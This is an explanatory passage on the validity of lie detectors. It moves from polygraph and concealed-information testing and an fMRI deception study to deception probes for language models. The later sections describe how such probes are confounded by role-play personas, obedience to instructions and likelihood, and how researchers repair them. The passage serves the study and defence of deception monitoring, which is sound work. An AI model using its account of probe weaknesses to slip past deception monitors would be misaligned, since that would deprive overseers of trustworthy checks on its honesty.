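Suppose a suspect's skin-conductance line rises by 32 millimetres after the first robbery question and by 10 after the comparison question before it. The ratio is 3.2, so the score is −2. The blood-pressure line rises by 12 millimetres and 8 millimetres, a ratio of 1.5, so the score is −1. With invented scores for the other two questions, the first chart might look like this:

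| | Breathing | Skin conductance | Blood pressure | Finger pulse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robbery question | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Second robbery question | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Third robbery question | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Whole chart | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

If the second and third charts score −1 and −3, the grand total is −8. The examiner judges a suspect deceptive at −6 or lower and truthful at +6 or higher, so this suspect fails. If the third chart had scored zero, the total of −5 would have been inconclusive, and the examiner would have run two more charts.

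The size of a reaction matters only relative to the one it is compared with. A suspect whose skin-conductance line rose by 16 millimetres for the robbery question and 5 for the comparison question would also score −2. People can therefore fail because the accusation disturbed them a lot or because the comparison question barely did.

### From lying to the chart

The total of −8 shows that the suspect reacted more strongly to the robbery questions than to the comparison questions. To conclude that the suspect lied, the examiner has to rely on a chain of three assumptions:

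1. Lying about the robbery produces a mental state that the suspect's other answers do not.
2. That state produces distinctive bodily responses.
3. Nothing else in the test produces those responses.

Polygraph researchers have never agreed on which mental state the test responds to. Marston thought it was fear. Later writers proposed a conflict between the habit of answering honestly and the motive to lie, an emotional reaction that people learn to associate with lying as they grow up, or the threat of punishment. The National Research Council found that nobody had investigated any of these theories in detail during polygraph tests. It also noted that, under certain conditions, all of them predict that some truthful people will react as liars do. For example, if conflict causes the reaction, an innocent person who expects a false accusation may feel in conflict with the examiner and react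 too.

An item can stand out on a polygraph chart because it matters to the person, even when the person is telling the truth about it. Sol Kugelmass, Israel Lieblich and Zeev Bergman (1967) showed this in an experiment where each person picked one card from a set. One group then denied having picked any of the cards, so they lied only about the chosen card. The other group claimed to have picked every card, which was true only of the chosen one. In both groups, the chosen card produced a different reaction from the others. Lying may still add to the reaction in a criminal investigation, where more is at stake than in a card experiment.

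The first assumption also fails if a liar does not feel what the theory predicts. Synnott and colleagues regard this as the main theoretical weakness of the comparison question test, because the test depends heavily on the liar being afraid. The psychologist Paul Ekman has described liars who enjoy the challenge of deceiving someone, a feeling he called "duping delight".

But ordinary composure would not be enough to pass. A robber whose skin-conductance line rose by only 6 millimetres for the robbery question and 2 for the comparison question would still score −2. To pass, a liar has to react more strongly to the comparison questions than to the questions about the crime. This could happen if the robber had rehearsed the story until it became routine, or had once embezzled a large sum and was more worried about the question on stealing from an employer. The polygraph failed to detect Aldrich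 Ames, a CIA officer who spied against the United States for years, according to a Federation of American Scientists note on the death of the psychologist David Lykken in 2006. His case shows that a liar can escape detection, but not that calmness was the reason.

### Responses with many causes

A respectable theory once supported the second assumption, that a particular mental state produces distinctive bodily responses. In 1929 the physiologist Walter Cannon proposed that emergencies trigger a general activation of the body, known as the fight-or-flight reaction. If that were right, the channels of a polygraph would all measure the same underlying arousal, and combining them would average out their errors.

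Later research did not support the idea of general activation. The National Research Council reports that bodily measures such as heart rate and skin conductance are usually weakly correlated, and that these two move in opposite directions during some tasks. The same stressful event can also affect two people very differently. A polygraph chart therefore does not give four independent readings of one quantity.

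Each channel also records a *non-specific response*, one that several different causes can produce. Many things raise skin conductance, so it is hard to infer the cause of a rise, and in some people conductance often rises for no apparent reason. Blood pressure responds to mental effort and to the expectation of a threat. People can easily control their breathing, and a sharp intake of breath reliably changes skin conductance too. The National Research Council compares the problem with "white-coat hypertension", in which a patient's blood pressure rises because a doctor is measuring it.

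A non-specific response can still be useful if the procedure rules out its other causes, as sealing the tube did for the thermometer. In the comparison question test, the comparison questions are supposed to rule them out.

They can deal with some kinds of fear. Suppose an honest suspect's skin-conductance line rises by 10 millimetres for the robbery question and 20 for the comparison question, giving a score of +1. If a harsh examiner makes the suspect twice as reactive to everything, the figures become 20 and 40 and the score is still +1. A stress gauge without comparison questions would have treated the extra stress as a sign of lying. (If the harshness instead added 10 millimetres to both reactions, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and the score would normally be zero.)

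The comparison fails if the fear concerns the accusation itself. If the harsh examiner quadruples only the reaction to the robbery question, the figures are 40 and 20, and the honest suspect scores −1. The frightened innocent people at risk are therefore those with a particular reason to react to the relevant questions, and such reasons are easy to find. The National Research Council suggests that a weapons scientist might react more to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about taking something that belonged to someone else. The British Psychological Society, quoted by Synnott and colleagues, imagines a man wrongly suspected of murdering his beloved wife. Any question about her brings back strong feelings. An earlier false accusation could have the same effect, as could the belief that the examiner has already decided who is guilty.

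Some laboratory evidence suggests that the setting may affect some groups more than others. In experiments reviewed by the National Research Council, members of racially stigmatised groups showed larger rises in blood pressure while answering difficult test items in situations where negative stereotypes about them were likely. The participants wore blood-pressure cuffs and other sensors, much as in a polygraph test, but nobody asked them to lie. The differences appeared during the tasks but not at rest, so they might also be larger for relevant questions than for comparison questions. The experiments did not test this and do not show that polygraph tests are biased against any group.

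Defenders of the test answer that a skilled examiner can choose comparison questions that worry an innocent person more than the accusation does. This may often be possible, but the examiner can't tell from the chart whether it has worked, because an innocent suspect who worries more about the accusation produces the same pattern as a liar. The National Research Council found that no mock-crime study had independently checked whether truthful people find the comparison questions at least as disturbing as the relevant ones, or whether liars find them less disturbing.

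Most polygraph experiments have people lie and measure how often they react. An examiner instead has to judge from a reaction how likely it is that the person lied. Even a perfect hit rate would not be enough to determine this probability, which also depends on the false positive rate and the base rate of lying.

The National Research Council concluded in 2003 that the responses a polygraph records are "not uniquely related to deception". It accepted that tests about specific incidents can separate liars from truth-tellers at rates well above chance, but it had not found "any serious effort at construct validation". In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, researchers had a correlation with a criterion but no tested network of laws to explain it. The committee argued that without such a theory, success in a mock-crime experiment gives little assurance that the test will work on a real suspect or a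 trained spy.

### Each person as their own baseline

Polygraph researchers reply to their critics that nobody claims the instrument measures lies. Nelson, a polygraph examiner who was then president of the American Polygraph Association, writes that the instruments "do not actually measure lies". They record a person's responses to questions, and the examiner uses statistics on past responses from truthful and deceptive people to estimate which group the person belongs to. The forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin, who helped to introduce polygraph testing of sex offenders in Britain, also denies that the polygraph is a lie detector. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a recorded debate with the psychologist Aldert Vrij, he argues that people respond more strongly to things they have experienced than to mere accusations.

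Honts has put more weight on results. Vrij, his opponent in the same debate, summarises his position as that the test works, so it doesn't matter much if nobody can explain why. Honts has done much to collect those results. Honts, Thurber and Handler combined 138 datasets in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*. In an earlier exchange, the psychologist John Furedy had called the test inherently subjective, and Honts, Kircher and Raskin replied in *Polygrapher's Dilemma or Psychologist's Chimaera* that Furedy had described it inaccurately.

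Nelson's reply is correct but incomplete. Thermometers also measure indirectly, but the examiner's verdict is about deception, and the statistics support that verdict only if the person being tested resembles the people whose data produced them. Even then, a truthful person who is terrified of the accusation may produce a chart that looks deceptive.

The second part of the reply is that each examinee serves as their own baseline. A single cutoff for everyone would make less reactive groups look more honest. Lykken reported, for example, that Bedouin tribesmen in the Negev desert reacted far less on the polygraph than Israeli Jews did. Comparing two reactions from the same person removes that difference, along with differences in age, health or sleep that affect all the answers equally.

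Critics answer that comparison questions are not true controls. In a controlled experiment, two conditions differ only in the factor under study. A drug trial gives one group a pill with the drug and the other an identical pill without it, so a difference in recovery can be put down to the drug. "Did you rob that bank?" and "Did you ever take anything that did not belong to you?" differ in much more than whether the suspect is lying. The first is about a specific recent crime that could send the suspect to prison, while the second is vague and concerns events that may be decades old. The examiner also doesn't know that the answer to the second question is a lie.

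A closer control would be a question about a second, equally serious robbery that the suspect feels equally suspected of, but that the examiner knows the suspect did not commit. An innocent person should then react about equally to both accusations. The directed-lie test is not much closer to this control. The examiner knows the comparison answer is a lie, but a lie told on the examiner's instructions carries none of the danger of a robbery charge.

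Nelson accepts that a comparison question is not a control "in the strictest sense", but for a different reason: both responses come from the same person. If anything, that is a strength of the design. The problem is that the questions differ, and taking both answers from one person does not remove those differences. Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, argues that the test's implausible assumptions bias it against innocent people.

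The examiner's emphasis can also affect how strongly a suspect responds to each kind of question. Vrij says that examiners tend to stress the relevant questions when they think a suspect is guilty and the comparison questions when they think the suspect is innocent, which tends to produce the result they expect. The National Research Council likewise warns that an examiner with strong expectations could do this unintentionally. Repeating the charts would not reveal the mistake, because the examiner would stress the same questions each time.

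Some defenders have changed how they interpret a strong reaction. The US Department of Energy has screened employees with a comparison question test whose results are labeled "significant responding" instead of "deception indicated". The justification was that people show an *orienting response*, an involuntary turning of attention, to anything new or personally important, such as their own name heard across a noisy room. Ivan Pavlov noticed it in dogs that stopped performing a learned response when something unexpected happened.

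The National Research Council did not take this justification seriously, because it conflicts with how examiners run the test. They go over the questions beforehand, although familiarity weakens orienting responses, and they choose troubling comparison questions when the theory calls for dull ones. When a later attempt was made to base the test on a newer theory of orienting, Ben-Shakhar, Gamer and colleagues (2015) replied in *Preliminary Process Theory does not validate the Comparison Question Test* that citing research on orienting is not enough unless someone specifies how it connects to the test. They added that no theory could make up for the lack of proper controls and standard procedures.

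### Testing for recognition

Lykken had already designed a test that makes better use of the orienting response. In the *concealed information test*, which he introduced in 1959 as the guilty knowledge test, the examiner uses the polygraph to try to find out whether the suspect recognises details that only someone involved in the crime would know. The target property is therefore recognition rather than lying.

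Vrij gives the example of a murder suspect who denies having been at the scene. The examiner asks where the victim was found and reads out six possible places, such as the living room, the garden and beside the swimming pool. The murderer should react most strongly to the right place. An innocent person doesn't know which one is right, so the chance of reacting most strongly to it is 1 in 6. The examiner then asks a second question, such as how the victim died, again with six options. The chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the right option both times is 1 in 36. With five questions and five options for each, it is 1 in 3,125.

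The wrong options are much better controls than the comparison questions. To an innocent person, all six places are equally connected with the murder and equally frightening. Fear may make every reaction larger, but it shouldn't make the reaction to the right answer stand out. Being calm helps a murderer little, because the reaction is supposed to come from recognising the place, not from fear of being caught. In principle, the suspect doesn't need to answer at all.

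The calculation assumes that the options are equally plausible and that the reactions to different questions are independent. Suppose the correct option in both questions stands out, so that innocent people react most strongly to it half the time. The chance of a false match then rises from 1 in 36 to 1 in 4. To prevent this, an examiner can show the options to people who know nothing about the case and replace any that stand out.

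An option can stand out to only one suspect because of that person's history. Someone who was once robbed at gunpoint may react to the word "gun". The National Research Council imagines a murder committed with a nickel-plated revolver and a suspect who owns an unregistered pistol of another kind. The suspect might react to several questions about handguns without knowing anything about the murder weapon.

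A guilty person may also fail to react. Criminals forget minor details, such as the number of chairs in a room, and may never have noticed them, especially if they were drunk. Orienting responses also fade with repetition, so a well-prepared suspect may react less. A test that demands a perfect result therefore risks missing guilty people. Suppose the culprit reacts most strongly to the right option on 80 percent of questions, independently. With five questions and five options each, a rule that requires five matches would catch only 33 percent of culprits. A rule that requires at least four would catch 74 percent and would flag about 0.7 percent of innocent people.

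The greatest practical difficulty is finding suitable details. The investigators have to know them, the culprit has to remember them, and no innocent suspect can have heard about them. A newspaper report or a careless police interview can ruin a question by revealing the detail. Lykken thought that in one famous murder case the test could have been decisive only if it was given within hours of the suspect first being taken into custody. Japanese police have tested more than 5,000 suspects a year this way, partly because they control crime scenes and case information more tightly than most Western forces do. The test also can't be used in ordinary security screening, where the examiner has no particular event to ask about.

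Even a correct result does not establish guilt, because a bystander who saw the murder would also recognise the weapon, as would the person who found the body. Some researchers think culprits remember details more deeply than witnesses do, but it is disputed whether this makes a measurable difference to their reactions. If a suspect admits having been at the scene, recognition no longer distinguishes guilt from innocence.

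Psychologists have generally thought better of the concealed information test than of the comparison question test. In a 1997 survey by William Iacono and Lykken, 77 percent of the members of the Society for Psychophysiological Research who responded considered the concealed information test scientifically sound, compared with 36 percent for the comparison question test. Lykken was not a neutral surveyor, since he had invented the first test and criticised the second for decades, but the difference is what one would expect from the two designs.

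### Voice stress analysis

Voice stress analysis applies the polygraph's reasoning to the voice. A computer looks for changes, such as slight tremors, that supposedly accompany stress, and the operator treats the stress as evidence of lying. The method needs no cuffs or electrodes, so the operator can use it at a distance or on a recording.

Voice stress analysis requires the same three assumptions as the polygraph, and a frightened innocent person's voice may shake as much as a liar's. It also needs evidence that the software can detect stress in a voice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Quest for Truth* recounts that the scientific advisory panel JASON called voice stress analysis "useless" in a 2008 report to the US Department of Defense. The panel remarked that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be much cheaper and could still persuade people that a working lie detector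 was present.

JASON also reviewed lasers that measure heartbeat from a distance, thermal cameras that track skin temperature, and eye tracking, and found most such methods unproven for detecting deception. Better sensors can measure a response more precisely, but the response can still have causes other than deception. The National Research Council made the same point about measurements of brain activity, which many researchers hoped would detect deception more directly.

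## Experiments that separate lying from what accompanies it

Someone who lies for money may also weigh the gain, guess what the other person will believe and feel uneasy about breaking a rule, all of which involve the brain. Each of these is a possible *confounder*, a correlate that could explain a detector's success even if the detector doesn't respond to lying itself. If the liars in an experiment are also greedier than the truth-tellers, a detector that responds only to greed will appear to detect lying.

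Psychologists faced the same difficulty with questionnaires. They usually checked that a new test agreed with other measures of the same property. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that this was not enough. A test also needs *discriminant validity*, meaning that it does not respond to things it is not supposed to measure. Too high a correlation with a measure of a different property can therefore count against a test.

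In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Its section on sense of humour correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension section of a mental alertness test, but at only about 0.30 with the social test's sections on remembering faces and recognising mental states. If the three social sections had measured a distinct social ability, they should have correlated more strongly with each other than with a test of mental alertness.

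A measurement method can also create a correlation. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The children may have given high ratings on every trait to classmates they liked. That explanation is at least as likely as honest children being polite, which the researchers might have concluded from the ratings alone. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

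An experimenter can go further by keeping the suspected confounder and removing the target property. For the stress gauge, that means frightening people who are all telling the truth. If the lamp stays off, fear is not the explanation, though another confounder might be. The truth-tellers need to be as frightened as the liars were, because milder fear would make the gauge look better than it is.

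### Lies and selfish choices in a brain scanner

*Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Forty volunteers, with an average age of about 21, played two games in the scanner. The researchers excluded seven who made the same kind of choice more than 90 percent of the time in at least one game, leaving 33 in the analysis.

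In each round, the player sees two ways of dividing some money with a partner. Option A might give the player $10 and the partner $7, and option B the reverse. The partner chooses between the options without seeing the amounts, knowing only what the player's message says. In the deception game, the player can send "Option A will earn you more money than B" or the same claim for option B, one of which is always false. In the control game, the player can send only "I prefer that you choose option A" or "I prefer that you choose option B", so a player who asks for option A is being selfish but honest.

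The payoffs are the same in both games. Players had a reason to care about the payoffs because the researchers told them that partners usually follow the message, and paid a bonus based on one random round of each game. Every lie in the deception game is also a selfish choice, so a detector that responded only to selfishness could do well in that game.

Players recommended the selfish option less often when this meant lying (54.6 percent of rounds) than when it did not (61.9 percent). The players who lied most were not necessarily the most selfish in the control game.

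The researchers trained a computer program to predict lies from the brain activity of 32 players, tested it on the remaining player, and repeated this for all 33. For each player, the program compared an average image of brain activity during lies with an average image during honest messages. It told the two apart for 26 of the 33 players (78.8 percent).

The same program correctly distinguished selfish choices from generous ones for 23 of the 33 players (69.7 percent) in the control game, where nobody had lied. The difference of three players could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. The program did no better than guessing at distinguishing lies from messages that were merely selfish.

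Lee and colleagues compare this with a pregnancy test, which detects the hormone hCG. The test is highly accurate in the general population but does poorly in a group that includes people with certain cancers and other diseases that also raise hCG. Their brain-based predictor had looked accurate because the deception game contained no honest selfish messages for it to misclassify.

The experiment shows that a 78.8 percent success rate is poor evidence that a program detects lying. The nine-point difference between 78.8 and 69.7 percent does not measure how much lying contributed, because the shared signals and any signal from lying itself may overlap, and both percentages are imprecise.

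Even without the confounder, the 78.8 percent would overstate how well the method detects lies. To make the average images, the researchers first had to sort each player's messages into lies and honest ones, which an interrogator could not do. When the program judged messages one at a time, its AUC was only 0.566.

### Removing the shared signal

A signal of lying may still be mixed in with a confounder, and Lee and colleagues tried to recover one. Their program multiplies the activity of each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, by that voxel's weight and adds up the results. A higher total counts as stronger evidence of a lie. To correct for the confounder, they used a method they call dual-goal tuning, which adds the requirement that the total not predict selfish choices at all in the control game.

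Suppose, for example, that a brain has only two voxels. A selfish choice raises activity by one unit in both voxels, and lying adds another unit in the first voxel only. The program's weights are 3 and 1. An honest selfish message then scores 3 + 1 = 4 and a lie scores 6 + 1 = 7, so most of the lie's score comes from selfishness. Subtracting 2 from each weight gives 1 and −1. The honest selfish message now scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the lie scores 2 − 1 = 1.

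In general, let *b* be the list of weights and *c* a list of how strongly each voxel's activity goes with selfishness in the control game. The repaired weights are

*b* − γ (*b*·*c* / *c*·*c*) *c*,

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In the example, *b*·*c* is 4 and *c*·*c* is 2, so with γ = 1 the formula subtracts 2 from each weight. The researchers adjusted γ to bring the program as close as possible to chance on the control game for players it had not seen.

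The example also shows that the repair can make lies harder to detect. A lie's score relative to a generous, honest message falls from 7 to 1, so random variation that hardly mattered before could now hide the difference. In the real data, the repair weakened detection only slightly, but detection was already weak.

| Judging one message at a time | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
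| AUC for lies against honest messages in the deception game | 0.566 | 0.560 |
| Correlation with selfish choices in the control game | 0.084 | −0.007 |
| AUC for lies against merely selfish messages | about 0.5 | 0.533 |

The last row is the most important because an AUC above 0.5 for lies against selfish messages is positive evidence that the repair worked. Finding no correlation in the control game might only mean that the study was too small to detect one. The effect in the last row is statistically significant but tiny.

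Two simpler repairs did worse. Deleting the voxels that responded to selfishness removed the confounder but also much of the ability to predict lies, since the same voxels often carried both signals. In the two-voxel brain, deletion would leave no voxels. The researchers also tried retraining the program with all the control messages labelled as truthful, but selfish messages still tended to score higher than generous ones, because the program could fit the labels by moving its cutoff.

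After the repair, activity at the left occipital pole, which processes vision, no longer predicted lies, though it had done so quite well before. Activity in the superior frontal gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to deception, still predicted them.

The signal that survived may not be specific to lying. Lee and colleagues point out that only the deception game requires players to consider whether a message is true, and that lying may take extra self-control, memory or concern about how one appears to others. An honest player who had to resist an impulse might produce the same signal. Another control game could test this if it demanded the same effort without involving a lie.

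### How a probe works

Experimenters can control a language model much more closely than they can control a person. They can ask it the same question thousands of times, change one word in the question, and record every number the model computes. Many researchers have used this access to build lie detectors called *probes*.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which also reflect the text before it. To train a probe, researchers feed the model sentences that they have labelled true or false and record one layer's activations at the end of each sentence. The probe typically multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights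 to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The brain-scanning study used much the same method, with voxels in place of activations.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an early probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, using a classifier slightly more complex than a single weighted sum. After training on statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, their versions judged statements about scientific facts correctly 81 to 83 percent of the time. When they negated the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent.

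Guessing would have scored about 50 percent. Misjudging a negated sentence means giving it the label that the original sentence should have received, so the probes usually responded as if the word "not" were missing. When the researchers added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

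A larger and more varied training set might fix this, but Levinstein and Herrmann also have a conceptual objection. A probe learns to predict the labels people give to sentences, and people can only label sentences whose truth they are sure of. Nearly all the true ones are also widely believed, easy to check and acceptable to say. A probe that detected "true and widely believed" would do as well in training and testing as one that detected truth.

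Researchers can deal with some of these alternatives by choosing better examples, such as true statements that most people reject. But to separate "true" from "true and verifiable", they would need true statements that nobody can verify, which they wouldn't know how to label. They therefore can't check a probe on the statements for which people most want one, those whose truth is unknown.

A probe can be trained without labels by requiring it to be consistent. Collin Burns and colleagues required only that the probabilities a probe assigns to a statement and its negation add up to about 1 and not both be close to one half. Levinstein and Herrmann tried this method, and their probes were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. Most had just learned which sentences contained a negation. Consistency can't single out truth anyway, because the probabilities that a statement is and is not "true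 and widely believed" also add up to 1.

This objection does not prove that any particular probe has learned the wrong thing, only that accuracy on labelled sentences cannot settle the matter.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

A model may say something false by mistake, so a probe that detects false statements does not necessarily detect lies. To detect deception, researchers often train probes on pairs of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. In both cases, they then insert the same partial reply, such as "The blue whale is the...", which ends before it is clear whether the sentence will be true. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

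The model tells no lie of its own in this training data. The probe may learn to detect an intention to deceive, or it may learn to detect a model playing a deceptive character. Natarajan and colleagues favour the first interpretation. They trained 2,000 probes on one model and found that the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5 percent for the choice of facts. But this doesn't show which aspect of the instructions the probes detect.

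Some of their other results suggest that the probe may be responding to role-play. A probe trained on the standard instructions often flagged fiction as deceptive. In another test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before its crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

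Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, applied Campbell and Fiske's idea by writing test cases that look deceptive, for instance because they involve sarcasm or playing a role, but contain no intention to deceive. Two widely used deception probes often flagged these cases as deceptive.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should train separate probes for different kinds of deception, such as concealing something or lying under pressure. Choosing the best of 16 such probes for each dataset raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797. However, they chose the probes after seeing the results, so the gain is an upper limit. A user would also need to know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

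### Truth against obedience

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes respond to the truth of an answer or to the role the model is playing. Three language models each answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a persona whose beliefs conflict with the facts, for a total of 8,916 responses. The 15 personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. All the assistant's answers were true, and all the personas' answers were false.

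The researchers tried eight existing probe designs, one of them in two versions. Most did well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer, and no true one, followed an instruction such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction.

In the next test, the researchers put both answers after the persona's instruction. The conspiracy theorist said in one version that the moon landing was staged and in the other that it was real. The probes could no longer use the instruction to tell the two versions apart, and the scores of some probes collapsed.

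| Training data for the probe (Llama 3.3 70B) | AUC, separate instructions | AUC, shared persona | AUC, truth against formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after an honest or dishonest answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false sentences in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
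| True and false sentences, with answers that defy instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.328 is worse than guessing, so the probe usually rated the true answer as the more dishonest one. When von Klinski and colleagues instead put both answers after the ordinary assistant's instruction, the same probe scored 0.991. Inserting answers that the model would not have given therefore does not explain the low score.

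The researchers suspected three confounders and built a test for each, using cases where the confounder and the truth would lead a probe to opposite answers. The first confounder is likelihood. Models usually assign a higher probability to true answers than to false ones, so a probe might detect probability instead of truth. To reverse this pattern, the researchers showed the model many rounds of a quiz in which false answers earned points. By the last round, the false answer was always more probable.

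Another test checks whether a probe tracks the persona's beliefs. The instruction describes a character called Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. A probe that tracks Nora's beliefs will classify 13 as the truthful answer.

The last test separates honesty from compliance with instructions. Developers train models to be honest, so a dishonest answer usually also breaks a rule. The model must answer "What is 7 + 6?" with a number in square brackets. The researchers compare "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it.

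On Llama, all the existing probes failed the compliance test, with scores from 0.032 to 0.393, except one that had worked backwards on the original persona data. A probe can score this low and still respond to truth. Suppose a probe gives one point for a true answer and two for an obedient one. In ordinary examples, an honest answer is both true and obedient and scores 3, while a lie scores 0, so the probe separates them perfectly. In the bracket test, the true answer "(13)" scores 1 and the obedient answer "[11]" scores 2, so the probe gets every pair wrong even though truth raises its score.

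Only a few probes passed this test. One scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B, and two others scored 0.990 and 0.970 on Gemma 4 31B. The same training method can evidently produce probes that detect different things in different models.

### Is a role-played falsehood a lie?

Whether the shared-persona scores count as failures depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues say that a model lies when it contradicts its "default belief", which they define as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. (Whether the model really holds that belief is a separate question.) By this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request lies whenever it says that the earth is flat.

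On the traditional definition, an actor who says on stage that the earth is flat is not lying, because the actor doesn't intend the audience to believe it. The researchers defend their definition on safety grounds, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. That justifies wanting a detector of falsehoods, but not calling every role-played falsehood a lie. Natarajan and colleagues want a deception probe to ignore harmless role-play, so they could count a reading as a false positive when the other team counts it as a hit.

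Judging the answers by the persona's beliefs instead would reverse all the labels in the shared-persona test and raise the AUC from 0.328 to 0.672, which is still mediocre. The bracket test largely avoids the dispute because it involves no persona and everyone agrees that 7 + 6 is not 11.

A detector of falsehoods can also miss deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) points out that many forms of deception involve no lie. A model could mislead a user with a true statement, as Mary misled her boyfriend by telling him about Valentino's illness.

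### What a repair shows

Von Klinski and colleagues repaired a probe by changing its training data. The original data consisted of true and false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, with and without negation. They added questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. For example, they instructed the model to answer "No" to everything, then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. They inserted "Yes" as the answer in one example and labelled it honest, and inserted "No" in another and labelled it dishonest. A probe that relies on obedience or likelihood gets these examples wrong, so training on them discourages it from relying on either.

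On Llama, the repaired probe scored 0.976 in the shared-persona test and 1.000 in all three confounder tests. The researchers say the perfect scores are unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove these confounders. The persona result is more informative because the training data contained no personas.

Compared with the original probe, the shared-persona score rose only from 0.885 to 0.976 on Llama, but from 0.215 to 0.988 on Gemma 4. The researchers had also added a third topic, the symbols of chemical elements, but leaving it out hardly changed the results, so most of the improvement must come from the questions with an order to answer incorrectly.

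It is less clear that obedience explains why the other probes failed. On Llama, the probe with the worst compliance score, 0.032, still scored 0.901 under a shared persona. The model may represent putting a number in the right brackets differently from staying in character, even if both are forms of obedience.

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confounder tests, with scores of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990. It had also scored 1.000 when the true and false answers followed separate instructions, but it scored 0.171 under a shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further, unidentified confounders. One possibility is that a model playing a flat-earther treats the claim that the earth is round as the lie, while a character's private belief, as in Nora's case, has a weaker effect.

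Another probe on Gemma 4, built from only a "yes" and a "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", scored 0.916 under a shared persona but failed the confounder tests, scoring 0.257 on the likelihood test and 0.001 on the test with Nora's beliefs. Passing the confounder tests was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for success with the personas.

A successful repair shows that the detector could use something other than the known confounder, but that something may not be lying. Researchers also have to know what the confounder is before they can subtract its pattern from the weights, as Lee and colleagues did, or write new training examples to correct for it. The repaired probe still has weaknesses that nobody has fully explained. On Gemma 3, its AUC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was only 0.693, perhaps because the model was trained on so much text about that world that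 the fictional facts became entangled with real ones.

Researchers can rule out a whole class of confounders by making the lie and the honest answer identical. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses questions on hazardous subjects to which models sometimes deny knowing the answer. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model does know and honest if it doesn't. Across all of Llama's replies in the set, checking only whether a reply denies knowledge detects lies with an AUC of 0.916. A probe could therefore do very well on this set by detecting only a phrase.

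The researchers built detectors by comparing a model's activations in deceptive and honest roles, then tested them. Among the replies from Llama that used exactly the same words (78 lies and 112 honest denials), the main detectors of this type did no better than randomly chosen patterns of weights could. The result was similar on a second model and borderline on a third. On the fourth, one of the detectors did better than random patterns could.

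Al Zami and colleagues then built a detector of knowledge. They gave each model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, inserted the same denials after all of them, and compared the activations. This detector separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. But the answerable and unanswerable questions also differed in their wording. A program that read only the text of the questions could tell the two groups apart 95 percent of the time, and 86 percent in a later set with more closely matched questions. The lies and honest denials in the final test also answered different questions, so the wording of the questions was still a possible confounder.

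## Checking a lie detector when the truth is uncertain

Lee and colleagues could count their program's mistakes because the deception game recorded which messages were false. A police force checking its polygraph has no such record, so it has to find out who lied in some other way. Any mistakes it makes about who lied will distort the polygraph's accuracy figure.

Random errors in researchers' records of who lied make a good lie detector look worse. If a flawless detector judges 200 people and the records are wrong about 20 of them, picked at random, the detector will disagree with the records 20 times and appear to be only 90 percent accurate. But errors that follow the detector's own verdicts make a bad detector look better. If the researchers filled in their records by copying those verdicts, even a broken detector would appear to be 100 percent accurate. Polygraph researchers have mainly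 had to worry about this second kind of error.

### Mock crimes and real suspects

In a mock-crime study, researchers have some volunteers carry out a pretend theft, and an examiner then tests all the volunteers. The researchers know who is guilty because they assigned the roles. But the volunteers are often students who lose almost nothing by failing.

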